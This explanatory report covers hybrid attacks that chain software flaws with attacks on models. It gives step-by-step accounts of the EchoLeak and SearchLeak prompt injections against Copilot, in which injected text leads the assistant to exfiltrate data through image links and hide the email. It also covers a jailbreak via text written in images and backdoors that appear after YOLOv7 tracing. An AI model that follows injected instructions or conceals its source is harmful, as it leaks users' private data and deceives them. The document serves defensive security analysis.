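EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, found a way to steal this data by sending one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the chain:

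1. The attacker emails an employee. The instructions in the email appear to address the employee and never mention an AI, so Microsoft's prompt injection detector lets them through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves part of the email, which is long and covers many common office topics to make this more likely.
3. The model follows the instructions. It picks the most sensitive information from the material in front of it and adds it to the web address of an image on the attacker's server.
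4. Copilot normally removes external links and images from answers. But the filter misses an alternative notation in Markdown, the text format Copilot uses, that puts the address on a separate line.
5. The browser tries to load the image automatically. The page's content security policy, a list of domains from which it may load images, does not include the attacker's server. It does include a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address it receives, and this service passes the request and the stolen data to the attacker.

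The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect the email. The employee did not have to click anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email.

Aim Labs demonstrated the whole chain on Copilot. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and the fix came in May. That study analyses public information and does not reproduce the attack. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database rated it 7.5.

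Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack that criminals could use against a language model application. Willison (2025) considers it an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack chain of this type against Copilot, discovered in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot retrieve private data and hide it in a link. The user had to click that link, so EchoLeak's main advance was that it needed no click.

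A similar chain worked on Copilot a year later. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that starts when an employee clicks a link containing a search query, which Copilot treats as a prompt. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that the browser requests an image in the resulting answer before Copilot's filter removes it. The request goes to Bing, which the content security policy allows, and an SSRF flaw there lets the data out. Microsoft has fixed the chain on its servers, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no reports of real attacks.

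In both chains, the model's answer became dangerous because the browser loaded an image from an address the model had written. Blocking such images entirely would have prevented this, however persuasive the email or link was. It would not have helped against ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's research tool that *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes, because OpenAI's own servers sent the request. The user's browser could not block it, and the employer's monitoring might not have recorded it.

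### A new class of flaw or ordinary injection

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the model usually only carries the attack to an existing flaw. An unsafe database query or web page has the same consequences whether the text comes from a person or a model, and established defences work in both cases. This view fits Microsoft's advisory on EchoLeak, which calls the flaw "AI command injection" (quoted in The Hacker News, *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, 2025).

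Ravia proposes a separate category, "LLM scope violation", for attacks in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares this with stack overflows, a type of buffer overflow whose separate name helped engineers develop a specific protection against them. Aim Security sells protection against scope violations, so it benefits from a separate category, but the comparison is reasonable. The EchoLeak email contained no code and could have passed for a normal request to a colleague, so a filter for malicious commands would have had little to detect.

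David C gives a stronger reason to treat prompt injection separately. Parameterised queries solve SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but language models have no equivalent and may never have one. David C therefore recommends designing systems on the assumption that an attacker can manipulate the model.

The software flaw at the end of the attack chain is usually an old one, and developers can fix it without waiting for a better model. The prompt injection at the start has no complete fix, which matters most when the attacker wants an action that the application also needs to perform for legitimate purposes. For example, an assistant that sends emails for its user needs permission to send them, and a malicious email can look exactly like a genuine one.

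David C recommends reducing the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, a rule that comes from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger may do. This would have prevented EchoLeak, but it would also stop the assistant from comparing that email with internal files. Asking the user to approve each sensitive action keeps the assistant more useful, but the approval step can itself be flawed. Trail of Bits bypassed it in three AI agent platforms and ran commands without the user's consent.

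## A worked case: the flaws of one vision framework put together

YOLOv7 is an open-source object detector of the kind the warehouse might use, and its code contains several of the flaws that earlier sections describe separately. The network finds all the objects in a picture in a single pass, which is why it is called YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once". Academia Sinica, a research institute in Taiwan, developed version 7 and released the code with a paper. Users can train a detector on their own pictures, convert it and run it on an inference server.

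Trail of Bits reviewed the code in 2023 on its own initiative. *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) reports four engineer-weeks of work. Two consultants spent half of that time on a threat model, which sets out who might attack a system and how. Two others then reviewed the code, concentrating on the parts identified as critical in the threat model. Suha Hussain, who defined the hybrid exploit the following year, was one of the report's nine contributors.

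The reviewers read the source code and searched it for risky patterns with the automated tools Semgrep and CodeQL. They also used a PyTorch tool that checks whether a model still gives the same answers after conversion. They did not have time to compare the code for each type of model with the academic papers.

### Who could attack YOLOv7, and where

The threat model follows the data through a typical project. Pictures from the internet enter a training network, where YOLOv7 trains a model on them. An export program converts the model, and an inference server runs it on new pictures from the public. Configuration files, starting weights and third-party packages also enter the training network from outside.

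Crighton and colleagues list six possible attackers:

- a user who submits pictures to the finished model
- a supplier of software packages
- a supplier of training data
- an insider with access to a computer on the training network
- someone with access to the training computer itself
- a contributor who controls some of YOLOv7's code

Trail of Bits' blog post about the review, *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model*, counts twelve threat scenarios, but the table in the full report has thirteen rows. Six rows concern the dataset, three the host computer and four the YOLO process. Some describe attacks covered earlier, such as buying an expired domain that supplies training pictures. In another, the attacker takes over a program that monitors training and uses it to corrupt the weights in YOLOv7's intermediate files.

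The code review produced twelve findings, of which the reviewers rated five as high severity, two as medium, four as low and one as informational. Trail of Bits' *YOLOv7* (2023), a summary page, gives the same figures. The blog post instead opens with 11 vulnerabilities and mentions three of medium severity. Five findings matter most for hybrid attacks:

| Finding | Severity | What an attacker could do |
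|---|---|---|
| The documentation links to training pictures over HTTP | Low | Change the pictures during the download |
| A check for YouTube links accepts any address containing "youtube.com/" | Low | Supply a video from another site |
| YOLOv7 loads models from pickle files | High | Run code on the user's computer |
| YOLOv7 runs text from a configuration file as code | High | Run code on the user's computer |
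| Tracing, a conversion step, changes the model | Medium | Hide a backdoor from tests of the original model |

All five high-severity findings can lead to code execution. Flaws that affect only the data or the model's behaviour received lower ratings, for reasons that are not entirely consistent. Crighton and colleagues rated the YouTube flaw as low because it affects only the videos a finished model analyses, and wrote that it would be more severe if it let an attacker poison training data. The HTTP links do allow such poisoning, yet they were also rated low.

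The configuration flaw is in how YOLOv7 builds a model from a file that lists its layers by name. YOLOv7 finds each layer by passing its name to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, so an attacker who edits the file can replace a name with a command. YOLOv7 model files contain a copy of this configuration, which the training program processes in the same way. A careful reader could spot a strange command in the text file but would be much less likely to find it inside a model file.

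The other two high-severity findings concern system commands that YOLOv7 builds from text such as folder names and command-line options. For example, a user can add an extra command to the option that names a storage location. This is harmless on the user's own computer, where they can run commands anyway, but serious if a company offers YOLOv7 as a cloud service and lets customers set the option, the scenario Crighton and colleagues describe. A dataset's configuration file can also contain a system command, which YOLOv7 runs if the pictures are missing.

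Three of the remaining findings could stop the detector from working. A malformed image can cause a division by zero in the code that prepares images for NVIDIA's Triton server. A dataset link can lead to a zip bomb, a small archive that expands to an enormous size. An unsuitable image size can crash a converted model. The informational finding is that the project had tests for the model's accuracy but none for the code.

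The reviewers rated eleven of the twelve findings as highly difficult to exploit, all except the crash caused by the image size. By their definition, this rating means that the attacker may need privileged access, complex technical knowledge or a second weakness.

### How tracing changes a model

A PyTorch model is a Python program, and developers often convert it to the TorchScript format so that it can run without Python. One way to convert it is tracing, which runs the model once on an example input and records the calculations. The converted model repeats those calculations for every later input. If the program has a branch, where it runs different code for different inputs, the recording includes only the path that the example took.

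The backdoored detector from the safetensors example, with weights (1, −2, 0.5, −3) and bias 0.5, shows the effect. A yellow umbrella sets its fourth input to 1, which lowers an intruder's score from 0.5 to −2.5 and silences the alarm. Now suppose an attacker adds a branch to the model's code:

if the fourth input is 1, add 3 to the score.

The branch cancels the backdoor, so the original model detects the intruder with or without the umbrella. After tracing, the result depends on the example picture. The table also includes an empty yard with inputs (0.5, 1.5, 0, 0).

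| Picture | Original model | Traced on a picture without an umbrella | Traced on a picture with an umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person without umbrella | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Person with umbrella | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Empty yard | −2 | −2 | 1 |

In the third column, the tool did not record the extra step, so the traced model lacks it and the backdoor works. In the last column, the traced model adds 3 to every score and sounds the alarm even when the yard is empty. Warehouse staff would soon notice these false alarms, but they would find the backdoor only by testing the traced model with a yellow umbrella.

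Tracing can also change a model that nobody has tampered with, such as one with a separate branch for dark pictures. Crighton and colleagues found branches that depend on the input in YOLOv7's code, as well as calculations that tracing may not record correctly because they use outside libraries or mix different types of number. Tracing can produce warnings about such problems, but YOLOv7 saves and reloads a model before tracing it, which, combined with the unusual structure of its code, causes the warnings to be lost.

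Trail of Bits used PyTorch's trace checker to confirm the problem. The checker runs the original and traced models on further inputs and compares their outputs. The team generated an input for which the two YOLOv7 models gave different outputs, which shows that a differential exists, but they did not build a backdoor that exploits it. The checker can miss a deliberate backdoor because it normally uses random inputs. In the umbrella example, it would find a difference only if one of its inputs contained the umbrella.

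Crighton and colleagues recommend combining tracing with scripting, which translates the program itself, including its branches. For the longer term, they recommend `torch.compile`, a newer PyTorch tool that makes differentials less likely.

### From an HTTP download to a backdoored detector

The reviewers did not build a complete hybrid attack, but their findings suggest two. The first starts with the HTTP links. Crighton and colleagues describe an attacker who enters a developer's network and changes the downloaded training pictures to control what YOLOv7 recognises. Applied to the warehouse, the attack would have four steps:

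| Step | What the attacker needs | What a defender could observe | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A developer downloads the training pictures | A position between the developer and the server | An unencrypted download in the network logs | The reviewers found the links |
| 2. The attacker replaces some pictures | Prepared pictures and a way to alter the archive in transit | A hash that does not match a trusted copy, or strange pictures | Reviewers' scenario |
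| 3. The developer trains the detector | Enough altered pictures to teach it the trigger | Probably normal accuracy on ordinary pictures | Changed behaviour is the reviewers' scenario; the backdoor is inferred here |
| 4. An intruder walks past with a yellow umbrella | An umbrella | Video of a person but no alarm | Inferred here |

Step 2 is harder than it looks because the HTTP links lead to pictures from COCO, a public dataset whose annotations are in separate files. An attacker who controls only the picture download has to work with the existing annotations. The attacker could add people with yellow umbrellas to pictures whose annotations list no people. Training would then teach the detector to ignore people with yellow umbrellas.

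It is also unclear how many altered pictures step 3 requires. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 images and Souly and colleagues used 250 documents, but they tested other kinds of model, so an attack on an object detector may need more or fewer.

The documentation also uses HTTP for the validation and test pictures, which developers use to measure a model's accuracy. The same attacker could therefore alter the pictures that might reveal the backdoor. Testing with the warehouse's own photographs would avoid this problem, but the backdoor would stay hidden unless someone in those photographs carried a yellow umbrella.

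The attacker has to be on the network during the download, which may happen only once. But developers often keep and reuse a dataset, so the altered pictures could affect every detector they train on that copy.

### From a model file to a backdoor that appears after tracing

The second attack starts with a model from a stranger. In the reviewers' scenario, the attacker trains a model that reacts to particular images, but only after deployment. Extending the scenario to the warehouse gives five steps:

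| Step | What the attacker needs | What a defender could observe | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A developer downloads a model file | A registry account, or control of a site that hosts models | An unknown publisher or a missing signature | Reviewers' scenario |
| 2. YOLOv7 loads the model | A backdoor in the weights and a branch that cancels it | Unfamiliar code, or a scanner warning | The reviewers found the unsafe loading; the cancelling branch is inferred here |
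| 3. The developer tests the original model | Tests that take place before tracing | Nothing unusual, even with an umbrella in the picture | Reviewers' scenario; the umbrella is inferred here |
| 4. YOLOv7 traces the model | An example input without the trigger | A difference in the trace checker, if an input contains the trigger | The reviewers confirmed a differential in ordinary YOLOv7 code |
| 5. An intruder walks past with a yellow umbrella | An umbrella | Different answers from the original and traced models for the same frame | Reviewers' scenario; the umbrella is inferred here |

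Step 4 would probably go the attacker's way, because YOLOv7 traces the model on a random example, which is unlikely to contain an umbrella.

The difficult part is getting the extra branch into the model. A YOLOv7 model file contains weights and the names of layers, but the code that runs them comes from the user's copy of YOLOv7. Hugging Face's scan of one user's copy of the weights (*Upload yolov7.pt*) lists 21 items that the file imports, including YOLOv7's own model class. Someone who supplies an ordinary file of this kind can choose the weights but cannot add a branch.

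The attacker could try to exploit the branches already in YOLOv7, though this would limit what the backdoor can do. The attacker could instead publish the model with a modified copy of the YOLOv7 code. A malicious pickle could also add the branch by running code as it loads, but an attacker who can do that already controls the computer and has simpler options. Hiding the backdoor until after tracing would then mainly help the model pass its tests. Crighton and colleagues do not specify a route.

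Step 3 also depends on how the developer tests the model. YOLOv7's detection program has an option to switch tracing off, so it evidently traces models by default. A developer who uses this program with its default settings tests the traced model, and a picture with an umbrella would reveal the backdoor. The attack hides the backdoor only if the developer tests the original model and converts it afterwards.

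### What became of the findings

Trail of Bits contacted YOLOv7's maintainers four times between May and July 2023 but received no reply. The flaws were still unfixed when it published its findings on 15 November. It filed them as issues in the project's public repository and proposed replacing the configuration code with code that would build models from predefined blocks.

YOLOv7 began as an academic prototype. Trail of Bits points out that developers do not intend such prototypes for production, and says its review is not a criticism of their choices. Most of the flaws pose little danger to a researcher who writes the configuration files and trains models from trusted data. The risk grows when companies build products on the code. YOLOv7 had about 3,500 forks (copies that other developers can modify), and the computer-vision company Roboflow promoted it. Crighton and colleagues concluded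 that the code was unsuitable for security-critical uses such as autonomous vehicles. Trail of Bits advised companies already using it not to let their users supply datasets, models or configuration files.

A later change in PyTorch should make an unmodified copy of YOLOv7 reject malicious pickle files, but it should also make it reject genuine models. In the code that Crighton and colleagues quote, YOLOv7 loads a model without specifying whether to restrict the pickle file, so it follows PyTorch's default, which is now the restricted loader. According to PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, a file that stores a whole model object then fails to load unless the user turns the restriction off. YOLOv7's files store whole models, and the quickest way to make them load again is to turn the restriction off, which also removes the protection against malicious files.

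Many developers now use YOLO through the Ultralytics library, which attackers compromised in December 2024. The library is separate from YOLOv7, so its code does not show whether anyone has fixed YOLOv7's flaws, but it has had similar ones. According to vulnerability data published by Intruder, a crafted configuration file could run code in Ultralytics' older YOLOv5. The security company Aikido (2025) reports that later versions of the library also used `eval` on text from users until a fix in November 2025, two years after the YOLOv7 findings became public. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting ultralytics package* (2025) locates the flaw in the code for reading settings, checking image sizes and connecting to Triton. According to Aikido, Ultralytics also fixed how it unpacks archives in 2026, because a malicious archive could overwrite files outside the intended folder.

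By November 2026, Ultralytics had stopped running layer names as code. The library now looks up each name and rejects anything that is not a model layer. It also has a restricted loader for pickle models, which is off by default. It can export models to TorchScript, but a developer would have to compare a model before and after export to find out whether the conversion changes its behaviour.

The YouTube check now looks at the actual host name, so an address that merely contains "youtube.com/" no longer passes. But the check only decides how the library fetches a video. The code published by Ultralytics passes other addresses directly to OpenCV, so a company that wants to accept only YouTube videos has to enforce that restriction itself.

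The closest match to a YOLOv7 finding is in the dataset configuration file. If the pictures are missing and the file's "download" entry is not a link to an archive, Ultralytics runs the entry as a Python program. This deliberate feature lets a dataset's publisher include a download script, but anyone who trains a model with a stranger's dataset file may run the stranger's code before any pictures are downloaded.

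## Why a standard penetration test misses these chains

Trail of Bits found the parts of two possible hybrid attacks in YOLOv7 because its reviewers set out to examine a machine-learning framework from training data to converted model. Many tests are narrower. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. It describes practices that range from penetration tests to evaluations of a product's AI features alone. If one team tests the warehouse's network and another tests its detector, both may report good results even though an attacker could use the network to fool the detector.

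### From scope to report

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) divides a penetration test into four phases. NIST published the guide for US federal agencies, but anyone may use it.

1. **Planning.** The testers and the client agree on rules and goals, and management gives its approval. Nobody touches a system yet.
2. **Discovery.** The testers find machines, the services running on them and, where possible, the version numbers. They compare these with databases of known vulnerabilities and with their own knowledge.
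3. **Attack.** They try to exploit the vulnerabilities they suspect. Success may open up further machines, in which case they return to discovery.
4. **Reporting.** They describe the vulnerabilities, rate the risks and recommend fixes.

According to the guide, most of the vulnerabilities that testers exploit fall into eight categories, including insecure settings, buffer overflows, poor input checks and lax file permissions. All eight are system flaws, as one would expect in 2008. They still cover much of the warehouse's risk. For example, a tester might notice that any employee can overwrite the detector's model file, report a permissions problem and recommend a fix. But the tester would have no particular reason to check what a changed file could do to the alarm.

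### What a robustness test takes for granted

In a robustness test, the tester runs a model on ordinary inputs, then on altered versions of them, and counts how often the answers change. Agyemang and colleagues did this with Apple's system models. They inserted invisible characters into messages, added noise to numerical inputs, and removed or exaggerated some of the values. In 77,396 cases they obtained an answer they could compare with the original. Removing half of the inputs to a model that sorts people into income categories changed 67% of its answers.

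To exploit that result, an attacker would first need a way to remove the inputs, and a test of this kind does not look for one. Agyemang and colleagues also assumed that Apple's signed files were authentic and left attacks on model conversion tools out of scope. These limits are reasonable for one study, but someone else then has to test what the study left out.

The table shows how the two kinds of tester might divide the warehouse's risks. Good testers of either kind may do more.

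| Question | Penetration testers | Robustness testers |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker change the camera's pictures in transit? | Check, if the network is in scope | Supply the altered pictures themselves |
| Can a slight change to a picture hide an intruder? | Assume that the detector works | Measure how often it does |
| Can an attacker replace the model file? | Check access to the server | Assume that the file is genuine |
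| What would a replaced model do? | Treat the file as ordinary data | Test only the file they receive |
| Could an attacker have altered the training pictures? | Usually have no access to them | Usually start with the finished model |

Neither a standard penetration test nor a robustness test covers the step from exploiting a software flaw to attacking the model. A penetration tester may prove that an attacker can alter pictures, and a robustness tester may prove that altered pictures make the model miss intruders, without either learning of the other's result.

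### Servers in scope, data and model files outside it

The *Pre-engagement Interactions* section of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard contains sample questions for setting a test's scope. Testers use them to ask how many IP addresses, web applications and login systems the client wants examined. Clients usually identify the targets by address or domain name. The questions do not mention training data or model files.

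When a test includes breaking into a building, the testers do ask whether the client owns the video cameras and whether they should try to reach the stored footage. At the warehouse, these questions might bring the camera into scope as an obstacle to the testers, but not the model that analyses its pictures.

The warehouse's training pictures may come from a university's server and its starting model from Hugging Face, while a developer converts the retrained model on a laptop. A scope that lists only the inference server would leave out all three. PTES warns that a client cannot give permission on behalf of an outside provider, so testers have a legal reason not to attack the dataset's host or the model registry. They could still examine how the company checks its downloads, but only if the contract includes this.

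### Wrong answers look like normal operation

A tester can easily notice a crash or a stolen file, but a wrong prediction looks like any other output. In the robustness tests by Agyemang and colleagues, no run crashed or hung, however much the answers changed.

A tester therefore needs statistics, and even these can miss a backdoor. Suppose the warehouse's detector normally misses 2% of people, and a tester tries it on 5,000 pictures of people. The tester should expect about 100 misses, and chance alone will often move the total up or down by 10. Suppose also that one such picture in 10,000 includes a yellow umbrella, the backdoor's trigger. The probability that none of the 5,000 does is

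0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

The test would probably never trigger the backdoor. If one picture included a yellow umbrella, the tester might count 101 misses instead of 100 and would have no reason to investigate. Twenty pictures of people with yellow umbrellas would expose the backdoor, but the tester would have to think of testing such pictures.

IQT Labs, the research arm of the US non-profit investor In-Q-Tel, had to compare error rates between groups of people to find a bias when it audited FakeFinder, its own tool for detecting deepfake videos. *AI Assurance*, by Brennen and Ashley, describes the audit, which ran from July to September 2021 and covered ethics, the user interface, bias and cybersecurity. FakeFinder combines six models, and IQT Labs tested two of them for bias. One wrongly flagged genuine videos of East Asian faces 6.44 times as often as those of White faces. The bias was unintended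 and not the result of an attack, but a single false alarm would not have revealed it either.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that a conventional vulnerability is usually reproducible, but a prompt that makes a generative model produce harmful output once may not do so again. To test an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. A penetration tester who tries an attack once and records success or failure could easily reach the wrong conclusion about such a model.

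### Scanners match known software, not weights

Penetration testers often begin with a vulnerability scanner, which identifies the programs on a machine and compares them with a database of known flaws. Scarfone and colleagues explain that scanners find "surface" vulnerabilities, which exist independently of any others. Several low-risk flaws may be dangerous together, but a scanner that rates each one separately can leave the tester "falsely confident".

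IQT Labs' *AI Assurance*, an article on the cybersecurity part of the FakeFinder audit, describes a more careful version of this comparison. The FakeFinder team listed every library by name and version, matched the list to known vulnerabilities and then checked whether FakeFinder's code made each one exploitable. But the most serious bug was in FakeFinder's own code, so no database listed it. A software engineer found it by reading the program. FakeFinder trusted the file names that users supplied with their videos, which let an attacker write files outside the intended folder and then run code.

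Matching versions is even less useful for finding a backdoor in a model's weights. A database could list the backdoor only after someone had found it in that particular model, and the warehouse's retrained detector exists nowhere else.

Scanners can still find flaws that matter to AI systems. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing service that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, so a crafted video file could trigger server-side request forgery against internal systems. Microsoft updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. Testing only the service's AI model would have missed this flaw, but a scanner that could detect the installed FFmpeg version might have caught it.

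### How severity scores treat a chain

Companies often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide which flaws to fix first. The vLLM flaw's 9.8 out of 10 is a CVSS score. An analyst scores a flaw by answering fixed questions about how an attacker could exploit it and how much that would harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems.

The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains how these answers become a score. The system's designers sorted the roughly 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups. Experts compared the groups, and the designers used Elo, the rating method from chess, to turn the comparisons into a ranking. The resulting scale is intended for individual vulnerabilities.

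The guide does include advice on chains, though this is not part of the formal scoring. If one flaw gives an attacker what another requires, an analyst may combine the easier conditions of the first with the greater harm of the second. The guide illustrates this with two flaws:

| | Attacker's position | Needs an account? | Needs a user to act? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | On the machine | Yes | No | High |
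| Flaw B | Anywhere on the network | No | Yes | Low |
| B followed by A | Anywhere on the network | No | Yes | High |

Flaw B lets a remote attacker run code as a local user, and flaw A lets a local user take over the machine. The analyst should publish the separate scores along with the combined one.

To apply this method to the warehouse, an analyst would combine the score for the unencrypted camera feed with a score for the detector's weakness to altered pictures. The analyst can do this only if somebody has already described and scored that weakness, which often does not happen. For example, Stevens and colleagues found bugs that caused only wrong predictions, and those bugs never received CVE numbers. In such a case, the analyst would have a score only for the camera feed and could not apply the method.

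Under another rule in the guide, analysts should count only the harm they are confident an attacker can cause, which tends to keep the first score low. If a web server reveals an administrator's password, they should record a loss of confidentiality, but not control of the server unless they know that the attacker has somewhere to log in. This rule prevents exaggeration, but it also means that the score for the warehouse's camera feed should not include a missed intruder until somebody has shown that altered pictures can cause one to be missed. The YOLOv7 reviewers, who used a different scale, also gave a low rating to the unencrypted download of training pictures.

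CVSS can represent a hybrid attack once somebody has demonstrated it. The guide distinguishes harm to the vulnerable system from harm to a "subsequent system", another system affected as a result. An analyst could presumably record the silent alarm this way. The difficulty is finding and proving the chain, which the analyst has to do before scoring it.

### How Apple assessed reports about its models

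Companies that receive vulnerability reports also tend to judge each one separately. Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports. The first described a hand-gesture model that crashed any program that loaded it. It did so in all four attempts on an ordinary iPad. The code that reads the model's weights went through 378 rows, apparently without checking that the file was long enough. The other two reports described internal build identifiers and a storage address that Apple had left in its model files.

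Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports. It replied that the crash affected only the user's own program and "does not cross a security boundary". Such a boundary separates, for example, one app from another or an app from the operating system. The researchers agreed. The faulty code only reads memory, at an address the attacker cannot predict, so the attacker gains nothing beyond the crash. The researchers had suspected that one of Apple's background services might crash in the same way, but they could not trigger such a crash with a video showing hands or in a 13.7-hour run.

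The researchers did not report the 16-byte edit that changed another model's answers, because it requires control of the device. They also did not report that Apple's message filters labelled most of their phishing messages as "transactional", because they considered this a matter of accuracy. Apple therefore made no decision about either finding, so this case does not show that the company ignores attacks on models.

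But the case shows how the model half of a chain can be dropped before anyone considers the whole. Editing the weights does not cross a security boundary if the attacker must already control the device. The flaw that gives the attacker control would go in a separate report, and whoever receives it might never learn that the device will run altered models. Each decision is reasonable, but nobody involved is responsible for combining the findings.

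### After the testers get in

Penetration testers often aim for a shell on the target machine. PTES suggests agreeing in advance on what they should do once they have one. Its sample options are to look for more vulnerabilities on the machine, seek the highest privileges and try to crack stored passwords. All three could increase the testers' control, but none would show what an attacker could do to a model with that control.

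A test can continue past that point. *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* lists "post exploitation" as a separate stage, and Scarfone and colleagues recommend exploring how much further an attacker could go. They also note that testers can stop before an action that would cause damage, and altering a working detector would cause damage. A report that outsiders can run commands on the inference server is alarming enough to get the flaw fixed, so the testers have little incentive to spend another week on the model, even though a backdoor in it would remain after the fix.

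The FakeFinder audit went further than most tests would, but it still did not complete a hybrid attack. According to Brennen and Ashley, the team used a debugging console to access the detector models and their weights. The team also found that connections between FakeFinder's components lacked HTTPS, which exposed them to man-in-the-middle attacks. IQT Labs adds that users who could not create a restricted cloud account might give FakeFinder their own credentials, which could let an attacker alter the stored weights.

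These findings would give an attacker several of the kinds of access that model attacks need, but the two articles don't describe anyone attempting such an attack or using the bias tests to measure what a tampered model would do. IQT Labs did notice that the most direct way to run code through the file-name bug would stop FakeFinder from working normally, which its users would soon notice, so an attacker might want something subtler than a takeover.

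### Skills and time

Scarfone and colleagues say penetration testers need, at a minimum, extensive knowledge of networks and operating systems, advanced knowledge of vulnerabilities and exploits, and an understanding of how to avoid detection. A tester with all these skills may never have trained a model or calculated a gradient. In *AI/ML Security and Safety*, Trail of Bits claims that AI failures occur in the "seams" between disciplines and that a review by one kind of specialist misses them. The company gives no figures and benefits from this view, since the page advertises its mixed teams. But FakeFinder's auditors reached a similar conclusion and consulted experts in software, data science, law, design and media ethics.

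The skills gap is probably smaller for language models than for vision models such as the warehouse's. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple techniques often work as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. One model that accepted text and images usually refused text requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the researchers wrote the instructions on a picture. A penetration tester could learn to do this without studying machine learning. Making a printed pattern that hides a person from a camera takes much more specialised knowledge.

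Even a team with the right skills may run out of time. PTES gives the example of a client who pays $100,000 to test 100 IP addresses, or $1,000 each. At that rate, the testers would earn only $1,000 for a single important application, although testing it properly takes far longer than testing an average address. An inference server poses the same problem, because behind one address there may be several models, dozens of libraries and a long training history.

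PTES advises testers to set a fixed end date and add 20% to their estimate for interruptions. It also warns that unpaid extra work can put a testing firm out of business. Testers who find an unprotected folder of training pictures therefore have a good commercial reason not to pursue it without a new agreement.

The team testing FakeFinder had three months to examine a tool built by its own colleagues, and IQT Labs still says the test was far from exhaustive. The tool needed at least eight cloud servers, and the team did not have time to list every way of misconfiguring them. The team also gave up on fuzzing the video input because few existing tools could generate suitable frames and building one would have taken too long. By comparison, Trail of Bits lists two weeks of work for its safetensors review and four for YOLOv7.

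Models can also change more often than testers examine them. Scarfone and colleagues suggest that, because penetration tests are expensive and put working systems at risk, one a year may be enough. If the warehouse retrains its detector every month, an annual test would examine only one of the year's twelve versions.

### Whether the method or the scope is at fault

An experienced penetration tester could fairly object that chaining flaws is an ordinary part of the job. Scarfone and colleagues write that most penetration tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one. They recommend penetration testing because scanners do not show how flaws combine. Testers alternate between discovery and attack to find these combinations.

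One view is that the method is sound and testers miss hybrid attacks because clients define the scope too narrowly. Mirsky and colleagues' attack on hospital CT scans was a penetration test. The 2008 guide covers the way they got in, because it describes testers getting past physical security to connect to a network. PTES doesn't prevent testers from considering a model either. It has testers ask managers which data would create the greatest risk if an attacker exposed, corrupted or deleted it, and a manager who understands the warehouse's alarm might well name the detector's weights.

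Microsoft's experience supports the objection. In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the testers wrote prompt injections by hand. They used some in less common languages to identify a product's internal Python functions, then used an indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions. They ran the script to extract private user data. The testers found this chain because they tested the whole product, and Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend testing complete systems for this reason. They warn that attacks on a model alone may not work against the finished product, and that testers who ignore its filters, databases and cloud services will probably miss important flaws.

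Conventional testing also finds many of the most serious problems in AI products. BlueHat India's *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), a summary of a talk about the same team's work, ranks traditional security failures above prompt injection. It mentions credentials in the source code of Microsoft's Copilot, a flaw that testers can find without any knowledge of models.

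The objection is convincing for attacks with an obvious result, such as stolen data, but weaker when the result is a wrong prediction. Mirsky and colleagues had to train neural networks and recruit radiologists to show what their access to the hospital network made possible. A wider scope would allow penetration testers to do such work, but it would not give them the necessary skills, time or statistics. The scope is probably the main reason testers miss chains that end in stolen data, but only one of several reasons they miss chains that end in a wrong prediction, such as a failure to detect an intruder.

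Nobody appears to have measured how many hybrid attacks penetration tests miss. The claim that these tests miss them rests on testing guides, a few published audits and the judgement of practitioners, some of whom sell broader tests. Measuring this properly would require systems with known chains and several independent teams trying to find them. Microsoft's red team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024, but Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how many involved a hybrid attack or how many of those an earlier test had missed.

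## How often real attackers combine the two

The best public record of hybrid attacks in real use is MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by an American non-profit research organisation. The July 2026 release has 68 case studies. MITRE labels 50 of them exercises, typically attacks that researchers carried out to show that it could be done, and the other 18 incidents. Not all the incidents are crimes. One concerns a badly configured code repository at the face-recognition company Clearview AI, where the only intruders MITRE names are security researchers.

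### Sorting the 18 incidents

The table sorts the incidents by what the attackers did, according to MITRE's summaries. A case counts as chained if the attacker exploited a system flaw (including stolen or exposed credentials) and also attacked a model. Failed attempts count, but harm that an attacker merely could have caused does not.

| Group | Number | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| System flaw only | 6 | Clearview AI's repository; a malicious package that replaced part of PyTorch; the ShadowRay campaign; stolen access to paid language models; malicious models on Hugging Face; a fake Postmark email tool for AI agents |
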